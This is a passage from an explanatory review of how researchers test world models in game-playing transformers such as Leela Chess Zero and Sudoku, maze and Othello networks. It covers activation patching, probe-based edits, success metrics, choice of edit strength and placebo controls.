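The first sum removes the old colours and the second adds the new ones. The researchers increased each αᵢ until the probe scored the new colour above all others by a fixed margin, and then rescaled x′ to the length of x. They did this at layers 5, 6 and 7 but did not intervene on the eighth layer.

An edit succeeded if the network's top move brought T one step closer to being solved. In all 36,440 test cases, S and T had no good move in common, so a network that was unaffected by the edit and kept solving S correctly would score zero. This is a cleaner baseline than in Othello, where most of the original legal moves were still legal after the edit. Some successes could still be luck, since there are at most ten moves to choose from and a network damaged by the edit would sometimes pick a good one.

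Both networks that had learned to predict colours followed the edit more often than the one trained only on moves. A later version of the study found the same on the 3×3×3 cube. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the colour-trained networks depend more on their encoded cube. But the probes also decoded the cube more accurately from these networks, and the edit uses directions from the same probes. A less accurate probe would make the edit fail more often even if the network used its encoded cube just as much. In a related experiment, average probe accuracy was 0.39 without any training on colours and 0.75 with a modest amount, so the difference can be large. The comparison between networks is therefore weaker evidence than the successful edits within each one. The researchers also chose the margin that gave the highest average success, which may inflate all the rates.

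Leaving the eighth layer unedited partly answers the objection to the Othello edits that a change at the last layer could raise the right move's score directly. The answer is only partial because the residual stream still carries the added vector past layer 8 to the final matrix. But as with the linear Othello edits, a fixed push on the move scores could not explain the successes, because a good move depends on how the 24 colours combine. The successes therefore support the claim that the network uses its encoded cube. They also test more of that encoding than flipping a single disc does, but only for one move, so they are weak evidence about whether the network would go on to solve T.

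The worry about a fixed push is more serious in Sudoku. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, with each token placing one digit in one cell. It solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in a given cell reached at most about 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a digit already appears in a given row, column or 3×3 box were perfect in the middle layers. The rules of Sudoku depend on these facts, since a digit can go in a cell only if it is absent from the cell's row, column and box.

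Their intervention is a mixture of a patch and an edit. They took the activation x₁ at the end of the clues in 300 puzzles, and the activation x₂ from the next step, when a digit d has gone into some cell. They then copied only three components from x₂, the ones for "d is in this row", "d is in this column" and "d is in this box":

x₁′ = x₁ + Σ_S (w_S · x₂ − w_S · x₁) w_S

where w_S is the probe's direction for row, column or box S, scaled to length one. The network should now treat d as already present and stop placing it in that cell, which had been its top choice. At layer 4, where the effect was largest, the average logit for this placement fell from 16.8 to −7.9, and the top choice changed in 99.7% of cases.

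These effects are large, but anything that damages the score of one placement will produce the expected result. Kniazev and Fijalkow find that the row, column and box encoding is absent from the early layers and appears at layer 4. Yet the same patch at the first layer lowered the logit by 14 and changed the top choice in 98.7% of cases. They also checked whether the new top choice was a valid placement on the original board, as a sign that the network was still working properly. It was valid in 72.7% of cases at layer 4 and 72.3% at the first layer, so this check doesn't distinguish layers with a clean encoding from layers without one. A stricter test would check whether d also becomes less likely in the other cells of the same row, column and box, and stays as likely everywhere else.

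If the digit d is already in a row, it cannot go in any other cell of that row, whatever else is on the board. A fixed change to the scores could therefore produce the whole effect here, though it could not for the cube. The structure of the final matrix would help, because its vectors for placements that share a row and a digit have a cosine similarity of 0.2, while those for unrelated placements are almost at right angles.

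The encoding also fails the "learned" condition for a world model, at least at the point where the researchers patched it. A digit can appear only once in a row, so "5 is in row 1" is the sum of nine yes-or-no facts about the input, one for each token that puts a 5 in row 1. A linear probe on the list of clues could compute it. Later steps in a solution are more interesting because the solver may undo wrong guesses. The same probe directions still separated present from absent digits almost perfectly there, but the researchers patched only at the end of the clues. The study is good evidence that the network organises its activations around the rules, and moderate evidence that it uses them in that form.

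### Patching the squares of future moves

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero also receives the current position as input, so it does not need to infer the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) instead looked for internal representations of future moves. Leela normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible continuations, but they studied the network alone, a 15-layer transformer with 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what it stores at a particular square.

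In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network that finds the knight move by looking ahead should depend on what it has stored at h4, even though neither of the first two moves touches that square.

To test this, they made a corrupted copy of each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece, so that the best move was no longer good. They then patched the activation for one square at one layer from the corrupted run into the clean run and measured the change in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. At layer 10, patching the destination of the third move (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the most influential of the other squares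 in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, which matter for obvious reasons. The average effect of that square was only 0.55, even though it was chosen as the largest of 61 effects.

The result depends on a careful choice of positions. Jenner and colleagues kept only the puzzles that Leela solved and a much smaller chess network did poorly on, about 22,500 out of 900,000. They also chose corruptions that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the small network. An extra pawn attacking g6 would make the knight move bad for a reason any network could detect, so patching would reveal little about look-ahead. This filter limits the findings to difficult tactical positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the player has sacrificed a piece, and the effects are weaker in the rest.

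The patch shows that information stored at h4 matters, but doesn't identify that information. The square could be important in the current position for other reasons, such as an open line to the king. Two further results make the look-ahead explanation more likely. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialised network. One attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens) in layer 12 also often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections at once. So there is good evidence that the network encodes and uses a future move in these puzzles. The evidence that it simulates a whole line of play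 is weaker, partly because patching the square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the patching to the fifth and seventh moves. The effects depended heavily on which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's square had a large effect when the third and fourth moves shared a square, but very little when the fourth and fifth did. Probes could decode the opponent's moves to some extent, but patching those moves' squares again had no significant direct effect. Cruz also patched 609 positions in which Leela splits its probability about equally between two lines. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as one would expect if the network compares them. Cruz says the results can't settle whether the network is truly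 planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

The network can also look ahead correctly and still choose the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed Leela's intermediate activations through its output stage to see which move each layer favoured. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move and the final output did not. When they repeated the patching on these puzzles, they found the same pattern as on solved ones, with somewhat smaller effects. In one puzzle, removing the single connection in layer 12 cut the correct move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, though the network would have played another move either way. This log-odds drop of 1.79 is about as large as the average effect at h4-type squares in solved puzzles.

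Sandmann and colleagues attribute these failures to a preference for safe moves in the last layers. They calculated a direction that makes the network put less weight on the opponent's threats and pushed the activations along it at layer 13. This recovered 71.7% of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same push solved 519 more and lost 129. Pushes of equal strength in random directions had much less effect. Their study gives a reason to interpret the claim that the network uses its look-ahead as meaning that look-ahead contributes to the scores. A patching effect measured in log odds doesn't show whether look-ahead decides the move.

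### Adding and removing parts of the state

Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, tested whether removing a fact from a network's world model is as easy as adding one. They studied two six-layer transformers, Stan and Terry, which solve 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes. The input lists the open connections between neighbouring cells, each followed by a semicolon, and then gives the start and the goal. The network outputs the path cell by cell. Encoding the connections is easy because the input lists them all. Attention heads in the first layer collect the two cells of each connection at the semicolon that follows it, and the experiment tests whether later layers use this stored information to plan the path.

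The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations after the first layer and looked for features that indicate a particular connection. Terry has one feature for each connection. Stan uses two, a general feature for semicolons and a specific one for the connection. To add a connection, the researchers set its feature at every semicolon in the input to the highest value seen in a small sample. To remove one, they set the feature to zero. They tried 200 mazes for each connection and counted an edit as successful if the network behaved as though it were in the altered maze.

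Adding connections worked more often than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from Terry. All the removals failed in Stan for a reason unrelated to its world model. The mazes in the removal test had more connections than Stan's training mazes, and Stan can't solve such mazes even without an edit.

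Another, simpler explanation for the asymmetry is that later layers could reread the names of the two cells, which are still in the input after the feature is set to zero at the semicolons. Additions don't have this problem. The failed removals are therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use the feature, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's case of two components that can each produce the answer alone.

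Adding a connection by editing Stan's activations worked in 35% of cases, although Stan would have failed if the extra connection had been in the maze's text. Stan learned a separate vector for each position in the input, so it can't handle inputs longer than those it trained on. Editing the activations doesn't lengthen the input. The partial success of these edits suggests that at least some of Stan's trouble with larger mazes comes from reading the list of connections rather than finding the path.

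Removing a chess piece was more successful in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024). The study trained networks of 8 and 16 layers on 16 million human games, written in ordinary chess notation and read one character at a time. Unlike Leela, these networks must compute the board position from the moves. Linear probes classified the contents of each square with 99.1% and 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for networks with random weights.

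For each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn is on c2" at several layers. The network's next moves should then be legal on a board without that piece. Without the edit, about 41% of sampled moves were already legal on that board, because the network sometimes chose another piece. The edit raised this to 90.4% in the smaller network and 92.0% in the larger one.

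A network could score well here just by no longer moving the pawn, without treating its square as empty. Moves that are legal only on the edited board are better evidence that the network uses its representation of the board, because they require it to treat the pawn as missing. One example is a queen moving to the square the pawn had occupied. After the edit, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal on the edited board, but only 85.4% were legal on the real board, down from 99.9%. At least 6.6% of its moves were therefore legal only on the edited board. For the smaller network, the figure is at least 8.6%.

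Karvonen also edited one layer at a time in the smaller network. From the first layer to the last, the success rates were 7.7%, 23.0%, 47.6%, 73.4%, 85.5%, 77.2%, 56.8% and 42.5%. An edit after the last layer can only change the move scores directly, and it did barely better than no edit. The high rates in the middle layers therefore depend on computation that comes after the edit. The edit in the first layer did far worse than no edit, so it must have disrupted the network.

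### Copied activations and computed edits

Activation patching requires a suitable second input, which Jenner and colleagues needed an automatic search and a second chess network to find. The patch copies every difference stored at the chosen square, so it can show where important information is stored without identifying what it is. However, a researcher doesn't need to know how the network encodes information or tune the strength of the intervention, because the copied vector is one the network really produced. After the patch, h4 carries information from the corrupted position while the other 63 squares describe the original one, a combination that may not arise from any real position.

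An edit computed from a probe needs no second input, but it assumes that later layers use the same direction as the probe, that moving along this direction changes nothing else, and that the push has the right size. Each assumption fails somewhere in these studies. Earlier attempts to edit maze networks with linear probes had not worked, and Spies and colleagues attribute this to Stan's double encoding, because a push along a single probe direction would also disturb the general semicolon feature. When Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe's readings for other pawns became less distinct. Searching for a suitable strength separately for each move raised Karvonen's success rate to about 98%, so many of the remaining failures came from the size of the push. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use the encoded state, while a failed patch is more informative if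 the two inputs are well chosen and no other part of the network holds a copy of that state.

The Sudoku intervention takes its strength from a real activation instead of guessing it, but it still depends on the probe for its directions. It also treats the three directions as independent. If they overlap, as the directions for neighbouring squares did in Baldwin's Othello edits, each change also shifts the activation along the other directions, and together the changes can overshoot the real activation they were meant to match. The cube edit has a similar problem when it removes 24 directions one by one, though the researchers adjust αᵢ to correct the probe's final reading.

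Karvonen's experiments on chess networks allow a rough comparison between directions taken from real activations and directions taken from a probe, although these directions represent player skill, not the board. One direction was the average activation in 2,000 games between strong players minus the average in 2,000 games between weak ones. The other came from a probe trained to tell strong players from weak ones. From positions reached by random moves, the smaller network won 15.7% of its games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. Adding the difference of averages raised this to 31.3%, and adding the probe's direction raised it to 24.7%. In the larger network the results were almost equal, at 43.2% with the difference of averages and 42.2% with the probe's direction. The probe's directions were more effective at making the networks play worse from the normal starting position.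 They cut the two networks' win rates to 3.8% and 7.9%, while the differences of averages cut them to 5.5% and 11.9%.

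## How the success of an edit is scored

An edit changes the probability of every move the network could make next, and researchers must reduce these changes to one number to report a success rate. The Othello studies counted wrong moves among the top N, Karvonen counted how many sampled moves were legal, and Jenner and colleagues measured log odds. These measures can give conflicting results for the same output, and an edit that only partly works can get a perfect score on one of them.

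### One output under four scores

Suppose four moves are legal on an edited board, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07. It gives eleven illegal moves 0.06 each. The top four moves are exactly the legal ones, so the top-N error is zero, compared with a no-edit baseline of about 2.7 in Othello. But the legal moves have only 34% of the probability. If the network drew its next move from these probabilities, it would choose an illegal move about two times in three. Giving all fifteen moves equal probability would put 27% on legal moves, which is almost as good.

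A cruder score checks only whether the top-ranked move is legal. This output passes, and would still pass if the other three legal moves had zero probability.

The logit difference measures the gap between the network's scores for right and wrong moves. One version subtracts the average logit of the illegal moves from the average logit of the legal ones. Log probabilities give the same result, because each is the logit minus a constant shared by all moves. Here the difference is 0.34, so a typical legal move is about 1.4 times as probable as an illegal one. In the unedited Othello games that Nanda examined, the difference was about 9, a factor of roughly 8,000. By this measure, the edit only weakly reproduces the network's normal behaviour.

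The scores can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.94 to one legal move and 0.001 to each of the other three, and spreads the remaining 0.057 evenly over the eleven illegal moves.

| Score | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| Top-N error (0 is best, 8 is worst) | 0 | 6 |
| Top choice | legal | legal |
| Probability on legal moves | 34% | 94% |
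| Average logit difference | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The second output scores very well on probability mass, although the network has missed three of the four legal moves. If the edit was supposed to make those three legal, it has failed at its main task. The missed moves make the logit difference low, but the logit difference doesn't show that this network would nearly always play legally.

### An 88% success rate in a chess model

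Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, scored their edits by probability mass. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million human chess games, writing each move as one token for the square a piece leaves and another for the square it moves to. On new games, the network's top choice was legal 99.9% of the time. Linear probes read the contents of the squares with up to 95% accuracy.

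In each test, the researchers deleted the piece that the network was about to move:

x′ = x + η ‖LayerNorm(x)‖ u/‖u‖

Here u is the probe's direction for that piece on that square, with its sign reversed. LayerNorm standardises an activation before part of a layer processes it. The strength η was 0.5, so the push was half as long as the standardised activation. This value came from trials of several values on 500 games. Lower values had little effect, and values above 5 produced nonsense.

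Their score, the legal move probability mass, adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could form part of a legal move on a board B:

LMPM(B) = Σ p(v), over every token v that is legal on B

On the board without the deleted piece, the average probability over nearly half a million edits was 0.888. The article's abstract calls this an "88% success rate", but it doesn't mean that 88% of the edits worked.

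The score also needs a baseline. Without any edit, the network already put 41.0% of its probability on moves that were legal on the target board, because it always gave some probability to other pieces. The edit raised this to 88.8%. On the real board, legal moves held 99.7%, so the edit closed (0.888 − 0.410) / (0.997 − 0.410), or 81%, of the gap between no effect and normal play. Scoring the edit by whether the top choice changed would have given 99.95%.

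The baseline matters even more for the comparison with sparse autoencoders. Davis and colleagues derived two further sets of directions from autoencoders trained on the same network, and they report a result of 41% in their abstract. This is less than half the linear probe's score and almost exactly the score for making no edit. The improvement over the baseline was statistically significant, but with some 400,000 edits even a negligible difference will be, and the researchers consider it too small to matter. They suggest that training an autoencoder only to reconstruct activations does not push it to separate them into pieces and squares. The article gives a single strength for all the edits, so the autoencoder directions might do better with a different one.

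Even 88.8% is weaker evidence than it seems because, as in Karvonen's experiment, the network could score well just by no longer moving the deleted piece. Setting the probability of that piece's square to zero and rescaling the rest would score about 99% without changing the network's representation of the board.

Adding random vectors of the same length left the top choice unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. The researchers also tried what they call a patch, using the activation from six tokens later in the same game. Moves legal on the original board then held 55.0% of the probability, and moves legal on the later board held 62.0%. They conclude that such a patch carries too much information. However, an ordinary patch replaces the current activation, whereas they rescaled the later activation and added it to the current one, which gave the network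 a mixture of two positions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a true patch would work.

Different move sequences can lead to the same chess position, and Davis and colleagues wanted to know whether the same edit should work for all of them. They took 200,000 move sequences, grouped those that ended in the same position, and measured the cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. At every layer, activations within a group were more similar than activations in general, and the difference grew from 0.04 at the input to 0.70 after the last layer. The researchers conclude that the representation does not depend on the move sequence.

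The test supports a weaker conclusion. Positions that recur often are probably early, and games that reach them share many moves, so some of the similarity may come from the shared moves rather than the position. Activations can also be similar without being interchangeable. A direct test would be to swap the activations of two games that reached the same position and check whether the predictions stay the same.

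### When the metric changes the finding

Before the chess experiments, Zhang and Nanda (2023) had already shown in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of metric can change which parts of a network look important. They gave the language model GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted them by substituting another landmark, and restored the outputs of feed-forward layers from the original run. Earlier work had suggested that the model retrieves the fact at the last token of the landmark's name. Restoring that token had 4.33 times the effect of restoring the tokens in the middle of the name when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the two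 metrics disagreed about which tokens mattered more.

Probability can also miss a component. GPT-2 Small can complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", although one of its attention heads makes the right name less likely. In the corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here required a drop of 0.027. The head's effect was −0.022, so it was missed. The logit difference has no such floor, and it did detect the head. Board edits have the same problem, because a move with almost no probability can't lose much more, even if the edit lowers its logit a lot.

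Heimersheim and Nanda explain that each component of a transformer adds to the logits, and that adding 2 to a logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When metrics disagree, they trust the logit difference most, but they warn that it can rise when a patch merely damages the network.

A short calculation shows how serious this can be. Suppose the right answer trails the wrong one by 5 logits before a patch, and should lead by 5 afterwards. A patch that destroys all the relevant information and makes the two answers equally likely brings the difference to 0. On the usual scale, where 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery, this gives

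(0 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 0.5

so a wrecked network appears to have recovered half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the individual answers as well, to see whether the right one rose or the wrong one fell.

They advise calculating several metrics, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits. They consider pass-or-fail scores better for confirming a hypothesis than for exploring a network. Most board edits are meant to confirm a hypothesis, so counting right and wrong moves is reasonable, but the constructed example shows why a continuous score is also needed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) follows this practice in a patching study of language models, measuring a logit difference, the model's stated confidence and how often its first token changes. Such scores can differ widely, as in the chess study *Linear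 Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence*, where patches changed the predicted outcome category much more often than the recommended move.

### Choosing the layer and the strength

Researchers usually try several layers and strengths before they settle on an edit. If they choose the settings that work best on the same cases they report, some of the reported success will be luck.

Choosing an edit's settings by how well they score on the test can inflate the reported success rate. The size of the effect depends on whether researchers choose once for the whole test or separately for each case. Karvonen reports the best result from each group of settings, and also tried adding the direction for an empty square before deciding that subtracting the direction for the piece worked better. With 5,000 positions, the random error in a success rate of 92% is less than half a percentage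 point, so picking the best of a few dozen settings would probably inflate the result by about a point at most.

Choosing the strength separately for each move is much more lenient, and Karvonen presents the resulting 98% success rate as an estimate of the upper limit. Another version also adjusted the strength for each move, but only until the probe's reading for the piece reached a fixed target, without looking at the network's moves. It did 1 to 2 points worse than a single strength for all moves, so the gain to 98% came from choosing each strength by its outcome.

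Some scores are easier to satisfy by luck than others. Suppose an edit merely scrambles the ranking of the fifteen moves in the constructed example. The top choice is then legal with probability 4/15. If a researcher tries ten strengths and the results are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (11/15)¹⁰ ≈ 0.96

Real results at neighbouring strengths are not independent, so the inflation would be smaller, but a useless edit could still look very good. A top-N error of zero is much harder to get by chance. There are 1,365 ways to choose four moves out of fifteen, so ten random rankings would include a perfect one less than 1% of the time. This gives some reassurance that the near-zero errors Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg found in Othello are not due to chance, even if they come from the best strengths for each sample.

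The measured effect also depends on how many layers are patched at once. Zhang and Nanda compared patching several adjacent layers jointly with patching each layer alone and summing the effects. In one set of tests, the peak effect was 1.40 to 1.75 times as high with joint patching. They recommend patching single layers first and attributing the effect of a joint patch to the whole group of layers.

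One way to avoid a flattering choice is to report every strength. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tested values of η from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 on 500 chess games. At 0.3, legal moves held 92% of the probability after the first move of the game, but the score fell sharply outside a narrow range. The best strength also changed as the game went on. At move x, the centre of the range was approximately

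0.3 + 0.7e⁻ˣ

which drops close to 0.3 within a few moves. Davis and Sukthankar suggest that activations carry more detailed information later in a game, and that a strong push overwrites it. The 0.5 in the larger 2026 study is above this centre for most positions, so its 88.8% may be slightly lower than the method could achieve. No single success rate could reveal how narrow the range is.

The other remedy is to choose the settings on separate cases. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of edits that make language models more or less likely to agree with the user, uses half of its questions to select the strength whose effect differs most from that of ten random vectors. It then keeps that strength fixed for the test questions, most of which were not used to choose it. *AmbiSteer* (2026) likewise selects layers and strengths on development sets. There is still no settled rule for what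 counts as the best strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the choice as largely heuristic and proposes finding the point where the output starts to break down, then looking below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports both the best layer's score and the average over layers. In a test of where the language model Gemma-2 stores its answer to science questions, one method matched the proposed algorithm 99% of the time at the best layer and 82% on average. A reader who sees only the 99% can't tell whether the result depends on finding one particular layer. The average isn't necessarily fairer, though, since a network needn't store its answer in every layer. The benchmark also keeps a private test set, so nobody can tune a method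 on it.

Held-out cases still leave sampling error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, criticises patching studies for reporting single numbers without it. For any score between 0 and 1, averaged over n independent cases, a simple interval extends

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the average and contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. With 500 cases and 95% confidence, that is 6 percentage points each way. For the interval to hold at all 41 strengths of Davis and Sukthankar's curve at once, one can divide δ by 41, which widens it to about 9 points. These intervals are cautious, and the true uncertainty is often smaller. They are valid only if researchers fix the number of cases beforehand, and Asiaee provides wider ones for those who check the results as they come in and stop when they look convincing.

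### Moves that should change and moves that should not

Every board edit divides the moves into four groups: newly legal, newly illegal, still legal and still illegal. A single score combines all four. Reporting each group separately would show whether the edit made the model more likely to predict the newly legal moves and whether it changed the model's predictions for moves that it should have left alone.

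Researchers who edit language models have formal versions of this distinction. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call an edit complete if it fully changes the target property and selective if it leaves other properties unchanged. They measure both with new probes, trained on different data from the probes that guide the edit, because an edit designed to change one probe's reading will naturally look successful to that probe. Their overall score is the harmonic mean of completeness C and selectivity S:

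reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but no completeness, so its reliability is 0. In tests of whether the language model BERT matches verbs to singular or plural subjects, every method improved either completeness or selectivity while worsening the other, and none was reliable at all layers. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses the same three scores.

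Those scores describe the edited activations, and a probe might detect a change that later layers don't use. *RAVEL* (2024) applies the same idea to the output. Its "Cause" score measures whether an intervention changes answers about the target attribute, and its "Iso" score measures whether answers about other attributes stay the same. *RAVEL* combines the two in a weighted average. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) weights them equally, so an intervention that does nothing gets 0.5. This makes the average hard to interpret without the two separate scores.

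If real games reach the position an edit is meant to produce, researchers can also apply the stricter test that Hazineh and colleagues used in Othello, which compares the edited network's output with its output on a real game. An example from Davis and colleagues shows what this could add. After the opening moves e2e4 d7d5, they edited the black pawns so that the board matched the one after e2e4 e7e5. The network's most probable piece to move changed from the pawn on e4, which could no longer move, to the pawn on d2, with 76% of the probability. Moving the d2 pawn is legal, so the edit gets full credit. But human players in this position usually move the knight on g1, so a network trained on their games would probably also rank the knight first if it had received the real moves.

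## Control experiments: placebo concepts, altered rules and untrained networks

Suppose an edit along a direction labelled "this piece is pinned" changes a chess network's estimate of who is winning. The researcher chose that label, and an edit along a direction with a different label might have changed the estimate just as much. Researchers need to compare the edit with others before they can credit the effect to pins.

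The no-edit baseline measures how much of the score the network would get anyway, such as the 41% in Davis and colleagues' chess study. Comparing an edit with this baseline doesn't rule out the possibility that the edit merely damaged the network, because damage can also change the score.

### Random directions are easy to beat

Many studies also push the activation equally far in a random direction. This controls for the size of the push, but a random vector has little effect on any particular thing the network encodes. If r is a random vector of length one and v is any fixed vector of length one, then in n dimensions

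average of (r · v)² = 1/n

In the Othello network, n is 512, so a random push typically changes the reading along a given direction only about 4% (1/√512) as much as a push of the same length along that direction would. It is therefore not surprising that random vectors rarely changed the top choice in Davis and colleagues' study. Many other meaningful directions might also have changed it more often than random vectors did.

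Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, looked for a fairer comparison. They pushed the activations of GPT-2 Small in various directions and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Pushing along the difference between two real activations had a larger effect than pushing equally far in a random direction. If activations are sums of features, such a difference is a mixture of features the network uses. Synthetic vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations had almost as large an effect, so much of the extra effect comes from pushing along directions in which activations normally vary.

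The better baseline changed two earlier findings. Features from sparse autoencoders had all affected the output more than random directions did, but only some types had a larger effect than the new baseline. Other researchers had noticed that replacing an activation with an autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction disturbed the output far more than a random error of the same size, and had called this pathological. Most of this difference disappeared with the new baseline. Lee and Heimersheim also found that directions pointing away from the original activation had especially large effects, so an edit that removes a feature needs a control that also removes something.

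Even a control direction with realistic geometry may not be strict enough. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, studied language models that answer a multiple-choice question after reading that an expert chose a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether a model draws on its representation of the cue when it later explains its answer. In one model, intervening along a direction that encoded the cue had a clearly larger effect than intervening along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled cue labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Only the remaining 24% to 39% could be specific to the cue. Eftekharizadeh writes the general rule as

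specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

where Δ is the effect on the output, I_C is the intervention on the concept, and I₀ is a control intervention built in the same way but without information about the concept.

The two interventions must also change the activation by similar amounts, and scaling both directions to length one doesn't guarantee this. For example, removing the component along v changes the activation by |v · x|, which is larger for a direction in which activations vary more. A fourth model passed Eftekharizadeh's test on one measure, but the two interventions differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

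Random directions are more useful as controls when an edit fails, because they can show whether the intervention affects the computation at all. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined language models trained by reinforcement learning to play a board game. Pushing activations along a direction for whose turn it is never switched the output from one player's moves to the other's at any of six layers. Random pushes of the same length did disrupt the output when they were very large, so the intervention was affecting the computation.

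The researchers in the same study also copied activations between boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece. As a control, they repeated the test with an unrelated board as the source, and that board's best move appeared in only 12 of 100 cases. They conclude that the original effect depended on the source board's content rather than on general disruption. However, if the patch had carried the whole board, the unrelated board's best move should have appeared more often, unless it was usually impossible in the new position. The patch may work only when the rest of the network's activations already describe a very similar board.

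### A placebo for pinned pieces

A stricter control is a placebo concept, a real concept related to the one the researchers want to credit. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* used one on a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays chess without searching through continuations. The network predicts a move's value by choosing among a set of value ranges, or buckets.

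The study concerns absolute pins. If a white rook on e1 faces a black king on e8 and the only piece between them is a black knight on e5, the knight cannot legally move, because that would expose the king. A linear probe identified pins much better than three baselines did: a probe on the raw board, which tests whether pins are already easy to read from the input; a probe on an untrained network; and a probe trained on random labels. These comparisons are good evidence that the trained network encodes pins in a form that is easy to read.

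An edit along the pin direction also changed the network's value predictions. As a placebo, the researchers used the direction for a broader concept, that of a rook, bishop or queen lined up with the king. If two black pieces stand between the rook and the king, for instance, the rook is still lined up with the king but neither piece is pinned. At equal strength, the placebo had a larger effect than the pin direction.

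The two directions were almost at right angles, so the pin edit barely changed the alignment reading at that layer. The directions can differ this much even though every pin involves an alignment, because a probe can rely on whatever distinguishes pins from other alignments. The value predictions probably respond to many directions related to the king's safety, and later layers may combine them. If so, it would be unsurprising for the pin direction to have a larger effect than a random one, and this would be weak evidence about pins in particular.

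The network may still use pins despite the placebo result, because a probe's direction can include components that help classification but have little effect on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence on later computation, which made edits substantially more effective and lowered median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. If the pin direction contains more of these ineffective components than the placebo direction does, moving activations the same distance along each will understate the influence of pins. Creating a real pin by moving a piece on the board, and comparing its effect with the edit's, would help show how large the effect should be.

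The edit often moved the predicted value into another bucket but rarely changed the recommended move. An edit that adds the same amount δ to the value Q(a) the network assigns to each move a can change many buckets while leaving the best move the same. The low rate of changed moves is consistent with an edit that mostly shifts the overall evaluation, but also with a network that uses pins correctly, because many real pins don't affect which move is best. Here too, the experiment lacks a comparison with how often adding a real pin would change the recommendation.

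Probing and patching also worked best at different layers, both in this network and in a smaller one with 9 million parameters. The Othello edits had already shown that a network's last layers can represent the board accurately even though editing there is too late to be effective. An edit at the layer with the best probe may therefore be weak, and the direction edited at the layer with the strongest effect may match the concept poorly.

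A forum post on the chess network Maia-3, *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight*, describes a similar correction. Causal tests had suggested that one attention head detects knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. The effect was real, but probes designed to challenge this interpretation showed that it was too narrow and that the head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves.

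### One network, two sets of rules

Chawla and colleagues reversed the design of the pin study, keeping the concept (the contents of a square) fixed and varying the rules. They trained Othello networks on mixtures of two games and tested whether they could use a probe for one game to edit the network's representation of the board in the other.

They compared ordinary Othello, which they call Classic, with three variants. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs it traps, but the rule for legal moves is unchanged. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. Iago has the same rules as Classic but scrambles the tokens that stand for the squares.

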